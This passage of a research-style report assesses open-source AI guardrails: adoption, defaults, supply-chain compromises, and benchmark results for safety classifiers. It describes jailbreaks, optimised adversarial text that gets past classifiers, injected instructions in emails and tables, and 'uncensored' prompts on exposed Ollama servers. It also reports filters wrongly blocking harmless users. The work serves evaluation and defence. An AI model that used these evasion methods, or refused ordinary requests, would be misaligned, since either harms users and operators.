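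An operator can reduce the risk of installing a malicious release by waiting two days before updating. This would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM versions, which were removed within hours. The delay is short compared with the weeks or months that many of the flaws in Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' study existed before they were fixed. Urgent fixes for holes that attackers are already using would have to be an exception.

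Users who wait for a tool's next release may never get one. LLM Guard's original repository is now read-only, and users who don't know that volunteers have continued the project may keep using an ageing filter that still appears to work. The OECD's catalogue removes entries that nobody has updated for two years. A framework that includes a safety tool could similarly warn its users when nobody is updating the tool any more.

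### Closed tools fail together too

Most of these problems also affect closed tools. According to Robert Trager, a single method usually got past the safeguards of all the major developers, so keeping those safeguards private hadn't given them different weaknesses. A company can also trust a paid filter too much, perhaps more than a free one, because the paid filter comes with a contract and a salesperson's assurances.

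When a vendor withdraws a closed tool, as happened to Discord with Smyte, its customers have no code to keep running or maintain. Because LLM Guard is open source, its users kept their copies and volunteers could repair the code.

Outsiders can also examine an open tool after something goes wrong. 三木 credits an outside group, FutureResearch, with discovering the March attack on LiteLLM, and after the October attack the security firm Socket analyzed the malicious package and described what it did. Customers of a closed service depend much more on what the vendor chooses to disclose. However, Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM's paying customers who used its private registry escaped the October attack. The registry is a separate distribution channel, which an open project can set up without hiding its code.

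Inspection also has limits. ROOST presented the release of gpt-oss-safeguard as a chance for everyone to study a moderation model used in some highly consequential products. But OpenAI's test results list the internal version separately, with a higher score, so outsiders can't assume that the model protecting OpenAI's own users has the same faults as the public one.

Openness can help an operator choose a backup filter with different weaknesses. The documentation of an open classifier usually names the model its developers started from, so the operator can avoid choosing two classifiers built on the same family of models. Two closed services may run the same model, and a customer of both might never find out.

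## Whether developers adopt the tools and keep them on

Supporters expect open filters to spread good safeguards, while some critics fear that many systems will rely on the same weak filter. Both views assume that many operators run these filters. Counting those operators directly would require access to thousands of private systems, so researchers use indirect measures. The table ranks five such measures from the weakest evidence of use to the strongest.

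| Measure | What a high figure shows | Why the next measure can still be low |
|---|---|---|
| Stars on GitHub | People noticed the project | A star takes one click and installs nothing |
| Downloads | Computers fetched the package | Automated systems fetch the same package again and again |
| Code that imports the library | A developer wrote it into a program | The program may never call it, or never reach users |
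| A check active in production | The tool examines real messages | Nobody may have adjusted it or looked at what it blocks |
| A check that staff tune and monitor | Someone finds and corrects its mistakes | (Last measure) |

The weak measures can conflict even for a single tool. The Linux Foundation's *Nemo Guardrails* page rates NVIDIA's guardrail library "very low visibility" for new stars over the past year but "exceptional" for forks, which are other developers' copies of the code. The page also shows strong search traffic but only 38 package downloads. The counter probably missed most downloads, since a library with so many forks is unlikely to have so few.

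Download counts can also be far too high. Suppose the refugee charity's programmer has a server that reinstalls every component whenever she changes her code. If she makes 20 changes a day, her one chatbot produces about 5,000 downloads in a working year.

Public code may not run properly. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 papers that present safety benchmarks for language models, 27 of which had public code. It used automated analysis and had people try to run the code, and found deficiencies that had not improved significantly over the period studied.

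Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* applies the third measure to agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. Datadog sells monitoring software, so it can see which libraries its customers' services depend on. It found agent frameworks at almost 18% of organisations at the beginning of 2026, up from just over 9% a year earlier. Applying the same method to safety libraries would still overstate protection, because a program can include LLM Guard without running any of its 35 checks.

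The difference between an active check and a tuned one can be large. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents and tests several versions of it on 2,000 conversation turns, 996 of which it should have blocked. The baseline version missed 249 of them. With an allowlist, which spells out what to permit, it missed 99, and after further revision it missed 47. Wrongful blocks hardly changed, at 36 or 37 of the other 1,004 turns. An operator with the baseline and an operator with the revised version could both truthfully tell a survey that they have a guardrail, but the baseline lets through about five times as much. (The developers used generative AI to write test examples, so real traffic may be harder.)

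### The study of 89 applications

In *Rising Fast, Prone to Risk*, a study separate from their work on vulnerabilities, Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues examined 89 popular open-source applications that can't do their main job without a language model. They searched GitHub for projects tagged with terms such as "llm", "chatgpt" and "openai", and kept the 312 with more than 1,000 stars. They then removed tutorials, lists of links, software for running models, irrelevant projects and projects without English documentation. However, they report excluding 122 projects and then another 52, which would leave 138 applications instead of 89.

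For each application, the researchers recorded which models it supports, where it runs, whether it stores or logs conversations, who can use it, how users log in, and what they can upload. They had no category for content filters, safety classifiers or guardrail libraries, so they did not report how many of the 89 applications had any of these.

The closest available figure is for access control, which fewer than a quarter of the projects implement. Twenty applications that can run a model locally had no access control at all, and two of those were meant for several users. Someone using a model alone on their own laptop doesn't need a login page, so the lack of access control is less serious here than it would be in shared systems. Of the 89 projects, 86 can run on a person's own machine and 52 support only a single user.

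Such a program can cause problems when someone installs it on a shared server. ChuanhuChatGPT, for example, stores chat histories as local files, so people who share the server may be able to find each other's conversations. Another application, ChatGPT Web Share, lets several people use one paid ChatGPT account. Its configuration template sets the database password to "password". An operator who keeps that setting gets an insecure system, so the tendency to keep defaults can do harm as well as good.

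An application without its own filter may still be filtered, since 79 of the 89 applications reach a model through a company's servers, where the company may run its own checks. But 46 applications support both remote and local models, and another 8 support only local ones. When the model runs on the user's machine, there may be no check outside the model. A useful repeat of this study would record filters separately for remote and local use.

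### What developers say they use

An early survey came from the AI Alliance, an industry and academic group in which Meta and IBM lead the work on safety. Spisak, Greco and colleagues collected 110 responses about the state of open-source safety in 2024, though their introduction gives the number as 100. Respondents rated safety as a concern for their applications at about 8 out of 10, citing legal risk, regulation and customer satisfaction, in that order. They most wanted better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming and better guardrails.

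The survey's respondents had joined an alliance with a working group on safety. About half worked for large companies, although such companies made up only 19% of the alliance's members. The survey's key takeaways don't include the share of respondents who were running a filter. Its sponsors also publish open safety tools, so they had a reason to ask what developers wanted from them.

In May and June 2026, a much larger survey by Notion, the investment firm Amplify Partners and the hosting company Vercel collected 1,053 responses from people building with AI. Among those who use agents, 90% said their agents could change data, compared with 52% a year earlier. To control their agents, 73% relied on human approvals and 60% on access controls. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) calls these "fairly primitive guardrails" and finds no consensus beyond them. Yaron (2026),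 in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, likewise sees "no settled control layer" and cautions that the results describe the respondents, not the whole industry.

When respondents were asked to name up to three things they monitor most closely in production, 15% chose safety or policy and 48% chose cost. The other 85% may still monitor safety, but less closely than their top three. Still, a filter that nobody watches closely is unlikely to get the kind of revision that reduced the misses in *Persona Guardrail* from 249 to 47.

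Interviews suggest that many teams prevent harm by limiting what an agent can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use. Six let the agent read data but not change anything, and three ran it in an isolated copy of the system. One team hid the real tools behind simplified ones, and another gave the agent the same permissions as its user. The last team found the permissions hard to enforce because the agent could get round them when tools and documents had conflicting rules.

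The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security. They regarded their systems as fairly safe by design, and the accompanying survey gives this some support, since 52% of the deployed agents served a company's own employees. But 69% also retrieved confidential or sensitive data, so a leak could still be serious. Low use of safety classifiers in such systems wouldn't be evidence of carelessness, because a read-only agent can't issue a wrongful refund even if someone tells it to. The teams were mostly in the Americas and agreed to take part, so the interviews are better evidence of how some successful projects work than of what is typical.

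People can also endorse safeguards in surveys without using them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports on interviews with staff who monitor organisations' computer systems for attacks. Nearly all recommended having the model look up documents before answering, to reduce invented facts, but only one reported doing it. Some recommended running models on the organisation's own machines to prevent data leaks, yet used commercial cloud models themselves. If security professionals leave out safeguards they recommend, a developer's approval of open filters is poor evidence that she has installed one.

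### What comes switched on

Which safety tools developers use depends partly on which ones are already running. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) compares the documented features of 30 agents. Consumer agents come with guardrails against harmful actions, while platforms for building agents leave the guardrails to their customers. For 7 of the 13 business agents, the documentation describes guardrails that the customer can set up, but no isolated environment to contain mistakes. Nine of the 30 agents have no documented guardrails.

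Documentation is an imperfect guide because a company may not mention a safeguard it uses, or may describe one that works badly. With that caveat, the evidence fits the three grades of default as follows.

| Product | Safeguard | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | Built-in guardrails against harmful actions | On unless disabled, or always on |
| 7 of 13 business agents in the same index | Guardrails the customer can set up | Closest to shipped but off |
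| LangChain, in the Columbia comparison of early 2025 | Guardrails AI, a library that works with it | Separate download |
| A Llama model on a home computer | Llama Guard | Separate download |
| Ollama, a program for running models locally | Access only from the same computer | On unless disabled |

The developers who most need a ready-made safeguard often get the weakest grade. A person who subscribes to a finished agent gets its guardrails automatically, but a small business that builds its own has to find the options and choose among them. (LangChain may have added safety features since the Columbia comparison.)

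By default, only programs on the same computer can reach a model running in Ollama. This protects against strangers on the internet but does not address harmful text, and an operator can open the model to the whole internet by changing one setting. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries that outsiders could reach. Arghire (2026) reported the result at the end of January 2026 in *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*.

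The figure of 175,000 counts every server that appeared at any time during 293 days of scans, including the 36% that appeared only once, so it isn't the number open at once. About 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports an earlier count of 10,600 open servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions.

SentinelOne describes the open servers as operating outside the guardrails and monitoring that commercial platforms provide by default. This description follows from who runs the servers, and SentinelOne doesn't report testing each one for a filter. Almost half advertised that the model could call tools, which may let an outsider do more than generate text. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used standard "uncensored" instructions that tell the model to drop its safety rules. The real number is probably higher,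 because SentinelOne could see only the instructions that servers exposed.

A filter in the operator's application would do little to protect these servers. If the charity put Llama Guard in its website's code but left its Ollama server open, an attacker could bypass the filter by contacting the server directly. Someone who checked the charity's code would correctly record that the filter was active but overestimate the protection it provided.

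The scan also can't show how often people change defaults, because that would require the total number of Ollama installations, including those that outsiders can't reach. The exposed servers would be a small minority of five million installations but a large minority of 500,000.

### Evidence from web security

Web developers have had optional safeguards for much longer. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner compared nine versions of the same website, each built by a different professional team for a programming contest. Each team had 30 hours and was not specifically told to consider security. Finifter read all the code for flaws, and he and Wagner also ran an automated attack tool.

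They graded the protection that each team's frameworks offered. Always-on protection stays unless the team abandons the framework. Opt-out protection works until someone disables or bypasses it, and opt-in protection needs someone to enable it once. With manual protection, the developer has to call a function each time. Opt-out protection corresponds to AI tools that are on unless disabled, and opt-in protection to AI tools that are shipped but off.

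For three kinds of flaw, the researchers recorded whether the whole site was vulnerable: poor session management (how a site keeps track of who has logged in), insecure password storage, and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site where she is logged in.

| Flaw | Teams with framework protection | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| Session management | 4 opt-out and 3 opt-in: all safe | 2: both vulnerable |
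| Request forgery | 1 always-on and 1 manual: both safe | 7: all vulnerable |
| Password storage | 1 opt-out: safe; 4 opt-in: all vulnerable | 4: 1 safe, 3 vulnerable |

Opt-in protection worked for sessions but failed completely for passwords. A likely reason is that developers had to deal with sessions to make logins work, while a site that stores passwords badly seems to work until somebody steals them. A missing safety filter is more like the password case, because the chatbot answers normally without one.

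The researchers found 91 flaws. For 37 of them, a framework the team already used had a manual protection that would have prevented the flaw. In 30 cases, the developers had used the right protection correctly elsewhere in the same program but left it out in one place. Only 2 flaws occurred where the team's framework offered automatic protection, including opt-in protection.

The contrast between 37 and 2 exaggerates the benefit of automation. The teams' frameworks almost never offered automatic protection against flaws that could occur many times in one program, such as letting an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser, so the developers had little automatic protection to ignore. The count of 2 is also hard to reconcile with the four teams that had opt-in password protection and stored passwords insecurely. One of the two sites safe from request forgery had only manual protection.

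Finifter and Wagner call their results suggestive. Three of their 19 statistical tests were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

The finding about forgotten calls applies well to AI tools. A developer who has to send each text to a classifier may remember to check what customers type but forget the documents the model retrieves, even though she knows how to use the classifier. A framework that automatically checks all text going into the model would prevent that mistake.

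The contest result applies less well to whether developers keep a safeguard on. Protection against request forgery normally adds a hidden code to each form, which honest visitors never notice. A safety classifier sometimes blocks honest users, and their complaints give the operator a reason to disable it. The contest also ended after 30 hours, before any customer could complain.

Some protections are also hard to build into a default because they depend on the application. Finifter and Wagner knew of no framework that automatically prevented users from exceeding their permissions, because this requires a correct policy for each application. Filters have the same difficulty with harms specific to a product, such as the asylum chatbot's unsafe referrals.

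### Why developers leave the tools out or turn them off

Some developers may not install safety libraries because they avoid outside libraries in general. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had built their agents themselves instead of using a framework. Some wanted to connect the agent closely to their company's own systems. Others found the basic program easy to write and didn't want a framework's extra code. Some companies' security policies prohibited certain outside libraries, which seems more reasonable after the attacks on LiteLLM. Two teams had started with frameworks such as CrewAI and dropped them before release.

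How much delay matters depends on the product. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 14.8% of respondents with deployed agents called slowness a critical obstacle, while 59.3% called it a marginal one. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, often because they worked in the background. A 50-millisecond classifier would not be noticeable there. But 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time, including two with voice agents that had to keep up with human conversation. Those developers have a much stronger reason to leave out a slow check.

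Cost is a more common worry. In the Notion survey, 40% of respondents said it regularly limited how ambitiously they used AI, and another 36% said it sometimes did. Many teams write safety rules into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each request. Datadog points out that this repetition adds cost and delay. It estimates that system prompts make up 69% of the text its customers send to models. Caching, which reuses text the model has already processed, would reduce the cost, but only 28% of requests to models that support caching used it at all.

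The model that an attacker is trying to mislead also has to apply these rules, so they aren't a separate check. A developer may still call them guardrails and see no need for a classifier as well. Surveys that use the word "guardrails" without defining it will not distinguish these rules from classifiers.

Wrongful blocking gives operators a reason to remove a filter they have installed. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared several commercial and open products and concluded that stronger security often makes a system less useful. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and included its own product in the comparison. The finding partly goes against their commercial interest, but it also supports their case for better guardrails.

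In the *Persona Guardrail* tests, for example, a version that combined the allowlist with a list of things to block missed 20 of the 996 turns it should have stopped, compared with 47 for the revised allowlist, but it wrongly blocked 82 harmless turns instead of 36. At those rates, an online shop that receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful, would stop about three more harmful messages with the combined version and block about 450 more harmless ones. Many shops would refuse that trade, and one that got this version as its default might switch off the whole filter.

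Developers may also think another general-purpose filter is redundant, since closed services usually include some filtering. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, and in Yaron's account of the 2026 survey, 94% of respondents used them at least some of the time. But more than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use three or more models. A team that relies on its provider's filter can unintentionally lose that protection for requests it sends to a cheaper model elsewhere.

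There is less evidence about unclear ownership. Datadog warns that scattering calls to different models through a company's programs makes it hard to enforce safety standards consistently. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 3% of respondents ranked governance as their main challenge, which could mean that responsibility is clear or that few people have thought about it. A filter could lose support if a security team installs it but a sales team handles the chatbot's customers, because the sales team would hear complaints about blocked orders without seeing the attacks that the filter stopped.

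### How far a default would reach

The web evidence supports part of the advocates' argument. Developers overlook protections they have to add themselves, so more systems should have a filter if it is on by default. How many more depends on where the default is set and how many operators keep it.

The earlier invented example assumed that 60% of operators used a framework with the filter on by default and that 80% of them kept it on. Under those assumptions, the filter stopped 34% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% for a separate download. The 60% now looks uncertain. It is close to the 61% of deployed agents that used a framework in the survey by Pan and colleagues, but only 29 people answered that question. Datadog's figure of 18% comes from a much larger group, though it measures use by organisations instead of agents and may miss some frameworks. At 18%, the filter would stop about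 10% of harmful requests, or 6.3% if only half of the operators kept it on, which is still more than the separate download.

The share of developers who keep the filter on has the weakest evidence of any number in this calculation. The surveys and scans don't measure it, and a 30-hour contest is too short to show it. Framework developers and hosting companies could measure it by recording how many customers turn off a filter that was on at the start, and how long it ran before they did.

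Companies that host models may be better placed than frameworks to turn on safety tools by default. In the 2026 survey, respondents bought the running of the model from someone else more often than any other part of the system (45%), and built it themselves least often (23%). A host that puts an open classifier in front of its models protects customers' programs whether or not they use LangChain, and customers don't have to install anything. This would help most at hosts of open-weight models that currently run no classifier, because closed services usually have filters already.

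A host can't set a default filter for people who run models on their own machines, so the default would have to be in a program such as Ollama. Of the 54 applications in Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' study that can use a local model, 38 support Ollama, so a filter there could reach many of them. It would need memory that a small computer may not have, and the operators who chose "uncensored" instructions would presumably remove it, as many users did with Stable Diffusion's filter. It would be more useful to an operator like the charity, which wants a filter but hasn't got round to installing one.

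## How much harm the tools stop

A filter that is on by default reduces harm only if it recognises harmful requests. The earlier estimates of a default filter's potential effect assumed that it caught 70% of them. In independent tests, open classifiers have scored both above and far below that figure, depending on the prompts. Even if the exact detection rate were known, it would not show how much harm the system would have done without the filter.

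### Familiar prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers built on work by Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. Each classified 1,445 prompts once, and an answer counted as correct if it flagged a harmful prompt or passed a harmless one. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, including jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, a standard benchmark called JailbreakBench, and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most of them presented a harmful request in professional language, for example as academic research or a company's security check.

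Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but was only 56.2% accurate on the public prompts.

These accuracy figures depend partly on the share of harmless prompts in each set. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A classifier that passes almost everything gets most of the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. The detection rates below, estimated from Young's totals, are ranges because the totals don't show how each classifier handled the ten harmless new prompts.

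| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

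The three best classifiers did get much worse at catching harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 appears to lose 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B caught about half in both, so it was consistent but not especially good at catching new attacks.

Granite Guardian 3.2-5B also shows how much can depend on the program around a classifier. It let through only 12.5% of the harmful prompts, but Young credits it with catching just 49.9%, apparently because the test software couldn't read its answers to the rest as verdicts. An operator who blocked every unreadable answer would stop 87.5% of the harmful prompts but also about a third of the harmless ones. Some of the unreadable answers were chatbot replies, which made up 11.1% of this classifier's responses and 13.6% of those from NVIDIA's. The replies included finished disinformation articles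 and scripts for manipulating people. Users would see them only if the program passed on whatever the classifier wrote, and there is no reason to design it that way.

The best classifiers may have done so badly on the new prompts because they had learned from the public prompts, or from others very like them, during training. The new prompts may also be harder, and Young acknowledges that either explanation fits the data. Some of the labels are also debatable. One example of a new attack is the question "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a company's security trainer might ask. A filter that let this question through hasn't obviously failed, even though the people who labelled the new prompts agreed with each other almost perfectly.

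The paper has a single author, and the new prompts were written for the study in styles that seemed likely to succeed. The margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points. All the tests used single messages in English. The sources the paper lists also add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445. The study is good evidence that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to unfamiliar wording, but one set of 145 prompts can't establish how large the loss usually is.

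### Open classifiers against commercial services

Young left out commercial services because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 systems in *POLY-GUARD*, including four commercial services: two from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail. They also tested a checker that runs on OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o.

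The researchers gathered more than 150 official policies, including the EU AI Act, guidance from bar associations and the rules of social networks, and extracted over 1,000 specific rules. They then used language models that rarely or never refuse requests to write messages that break each rule. To make the test harder, they also generated a harmless message on the same topic for each harmful one.

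The table gives results for messaging platforms and finance. The false positive rates are estimates from the published scores, assuming that exactly half of the messages were harmless.

| System | Type | Messaging: harmful caught | Messaging: harmless flagged | Finance: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Open | 85% | 39% | 77% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | Open | 82% | 48% | 86% |
| Checker using GPT-4o | Closed model | 78% | 25% | 76% |
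| Llama Guard 4 | Open | 55% | 22% | 61% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Open | 30% | 23% | 1% |
| Bedrock Guardrail | Commercial | 28% | 15% | 53% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | Commercial | 15% | 19% | 9% |
| Azure Content Safety | Commercial | 13% | 13% | 0% |

The best open classifiers caught far more than the four commercial services, but they also flagged many harmless messages, and no messaging platform could block 39% of its harmless traffic. They would make fewer mistakes on real traffic, where most messages don't closely resemble a violation. Some open classifiers did very badly, such as Google's ShieldGemma in finance.

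The commercial scores may be low partly because of what the services are for. A general moderation service mainly detects content such as hate, violence and sexual material, and its makers may never have meant it to recognise insider trading. Its score in finance is still a useful warning to a bank that planned to rely on it.

A newer version of a classifier can do better on one test and worse on another. Across 23 kinds of risk on Instagram, Llama Guard's average F1 (which combines detection rate and precision) rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. But on rules drawn from the EU AI Act, Llama Guard 4 caught 4% of violations, down from 53% for Llama Guard 2.

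Both Young and Kang et al. report that small classifiers sometimes beat larger ones from the same family. One example they share is the smallest Llama Guard 3, but it did only about as well as a coin flip in Kang et al.'s tests. It caught between 44% and 53% of harmful items in every domain, and its F1 stayed close to 0.5.

The team also tested how well the classifiers resist deliberate attacks. They took harmful messages that five leading systems had all flagged, added text meant to mislead the classifier, and used software to improve that text over repeated attempts. On average, 19.8% of these messages got past WildGuard, 64.5% got past the GPT-4o checker and 92.8% got past Granite Guardian 5B. The most consistent classifier in Young's study was a Granite Guardian of the same size, so a classifier that handles new wording consistently may still be vulnerable to an attack that adapts to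 it.

Virtue AI, an AI security company that employs two of the paper's authors, helped to fund the study, but none of the 19 systems is a Virtue AI product. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, and their comparison included its commercial service. On a set of very long attack prompts that Enkrypt had put together itself, the service got a perfect F1 of 1.000, while no other system exceeded 0.840.

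The competitors' results are more informative. Amazon's Bedrock scored 0.994 on jailbreaks that had already worked against leading models, compared with 0.622 for Llama Guard and 0.077 for Azure. But it scored only 0.112 on a popular collection of harmless prompts, many of which tell a chatbot to play a role such as a travel guide. Assuming all of those prompts were harmless, that score means Bedrock blocked about 94% of them, perhaps because jailbreaks often use role-play too. Azure had nearly perfect scores on four of the five sets of harmless prompts, but a filter that flags almost nothing would score equally well.

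dos Santos Neto, Kassab and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Responsible?*, a comparison by university researchers, tested LLM Guard, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service on two sets of toxic and offensive text. Accuracy exceeded 90% on one set, but the tools did worse on other measures. The researchers concluded that a chatbot with these filters could still show users dangerous content.

On this evidence, an operator can infer little about a filter's accuracy from whether it is open. The differences among open filters, and among closed ones, are larger than any consistent difference between the two groups. The asylum charity would learn more by testing several filters on questions that refugees ask, and open filters make that easier because no vendor's terms forbid the test.

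### Documents, tools and pictures

The tests so far mostly used chat messages, but the filter in a deployed system may also receive documents that the system has retrieved. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) had five open models judge 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, instructed to act as filters.

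On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of the questions. About nine in ten of those changes were for the worse, which lowered its detection rate by roughly 19 percentage points. When the models judged chatbots' replies instead of questions, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were mistakes.

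A single passage caused most of the effect. Having the models reason for longer, or warning them about the added text, helped only slightly. The charity could avoid much of the problem by sending the user's question to the harm classifier on its own and scanning the documents separately for hidden instructions. (Some of the researchers work at Oracle and Amazon Web Services, but neither company's filters were in the test.)

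Hidden instructions are a particular danger for agents, which can act on them. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten open detectors on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables that contained such instructions, and on 11,248 harmless prompts. Mozilla.ai publishes the software it used to run the detectors, so it has a reason to encourage this kind of comparison, but other developers made the detectors.

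PIGuard did best overall, catching 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Mozilla.ai considers it permissive enough to let harmless prompts through, but it wrongly flagged about a quarter of them in the email test, where its precision was 79%. Three other detectors caught every email attack but flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Another caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables, a weakness that testing on emails alone would have missed.

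The harmless items were ordinary prompts, while the attacks were inside emails and tables. A detector could therefore score well by reacting to the format, and it might flag far more harmless messages in a real inbox than in the test. A fairer test would include thousands of harmless emails.

Mozilla.ai also tested whether two open judge models could tell if an agent had called the right function with the right details. They had F1 scores of 0.09 and 0.38. Giving the weaker one three worked examples raised its score to 0.5, but it often contradicted itself when it judged the same calls again. In one case it wrote that a call met every requirement and then marked it as faulty. The models weren't built for this task, so the result mainly shows that a general-purpose judge can't yet replace ordinary code that checks a refund against the order.

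*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models and eight dedicated filters. When the harmful content came in a single form, the 15 systems caught on average 86% of it in text, 89% in images and 90% in audio, but only 42% in video. They caught 39% of requests in which a harmless sentence and a harmless picture become harmful together.

The same systems also flagged many harmless requests. The researchers paired innocent pictures with phrases that often appear in jailbreaks, such as "List steps in detail to perform this activity". On average, the systems flagged 46% of these requests, although someone could easily send the same words with a photo of a bicycle repair. One small model flagged 99% of requests even after the researchers replaced the pictures with blank ones, so its high detection rate on real pictures does not show that it can recognize harmful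 requests.

OmniGuard-7B, the best of the dedicated filters, flagged only 3% of the innocent pictures with jailbreak phrases, but it caught just 26% of the harmful videos. Two general-purpose models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored better overall, so an operator who can afford a large model for every check may not need a specialised filter. Some of the study's authors work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, and the team trained three of the filters itself. Bias in Alibaba's favour is less of a worry because other companies' models took the top two places.

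### When one request in a thousand is harmful

In the earlier example of a shop where 1% of replies were harmful, about 94% of the filter's blocks were mistakes. Harmful requests to a public chatbot might be even rarer, such as 1,000 out of 1,000,000. The table shows what a filter with a 2% false positive rate would do with those requests at two detection rates. The lower rate is Qwen3Guard's accuracy on Young's new prompts, which is close to its estimated detection rate on them.

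| | 90% detection | 33.8% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 900 | 338 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 662 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.3% | 1.7% |

Even with the better filter, about 96% of flagged requests are harmless. Blocking every flagged request would turn away 22 harmless requests for each harmful one stopped.

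A false positive rate of 2% may also be too optimistic. Qwen3Guard misjudged 8.8% of the harmless prompts in Young's test, and most of those were ordinary conversations. At that rate it would flag about 88,000 of every million harmless requests. Blocking some of these requests would harm the people who made them, such as a refugee who asks what to do about a violent smuggler and gets a stock refusal.

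The operator could have staff review the flags instead of blocking requests automatically. Reviewing 20,880 flags at one minute each would take 348 hours, or more than 40 working days. A second, slower classifier could reduce the number of flags to review. If it kept 90% of the harmful requests and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, 810 harmful and 999 harmless requests would remain, and 45% of the flags would be correct. However, it would also let through 90 harmful requests, on top of the 100 that the first filter missed.

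IBM met the same problem in practice. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's guardrail system, which includes a detector for content about self-harm. On test data, 96% of the items the detector flagged were about self-harm. IBM then ran it on text that volunteers had submitted to InstructLab, an open project for improving language models, and only 30% to 38% of the flags were correct.

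The detector's flags were less reliable on the submissions than on the test data because self-harm was so rare in the submissions, which people had written to teach a model new facts and skills. Its false positive rate was lower on the submissions, at between 0.18% and 0.32%, compared with 2% on the test data. IBM also reports that the detector missed no self-harm in the submissions. That may rest on very few cases, since the published percentages match 3 correct flags out of 8, 8 out of 27 and 6 out of 17.

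### A missed request is not always a harmful answer

Suppose the charity's chatbot has no filter and receives 1,000 harmful requests. Its model refuses 800 of them and answers 200. The charity then installs a filter that catches 90% of all harmful requests. If the filter's misses are spread evenly across the requests, it prevents 180 of the 200 harmful answers. But the same disguise may fool both the filter and the model. If the model answers all 100 of the requests that the filter misses, the filter prevents only 100 harmful answers. The filter correctly flags 900 requests in both cases, but it prevents at most 180 harmful answers.

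Young similarly criticises existing benchmarks for often emphasising obviously harmful requests that a well-trained model would refuse anyway. A filter can score very well on these benchmarks while adding almost nothing to the system's safety. The same filter also does more for an open-weight model without refusals than for a closed model that already has strong ones.

A request that gets past both may still do no harm. The answer may be wrong, too vague to use, or available on the first page of a web search. An output filter may stop it, or the chatbot may lack permission to carry out the request. Detection rates count all misses equally, even though one missed request can do more damage than a thousand others if it exposes every asylum seeker's address.

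Testing the whole system avoids some of these problems. The 2024 paper on WildGuard, an open classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, reported that putting it in front of a language model cut successful jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4%. That means the filter stopped 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is a strong result for a tool that anyone can download. Young cites it as evidence of what live filtering can do.

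Later tests were less favourable. Young's figures imply that WildGuard caught between 37% and 45% of the harmful new prompts. Kang and colleagues found it the hardest of five leading systems to mislead, but about one in five of their altered messages still got through, and it wrongly flagged many harmless ones. These studies tested the classifier alone, so they don't directly contradict the developers' result, but they suggest that the result depended on the attacks in the original test. If WildGuard caught only 40% of the attacks that would otherwise work, it would cut the attack success rate from 80% to 48%, a much smaller reduction than the developers found.

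### Results from live systems

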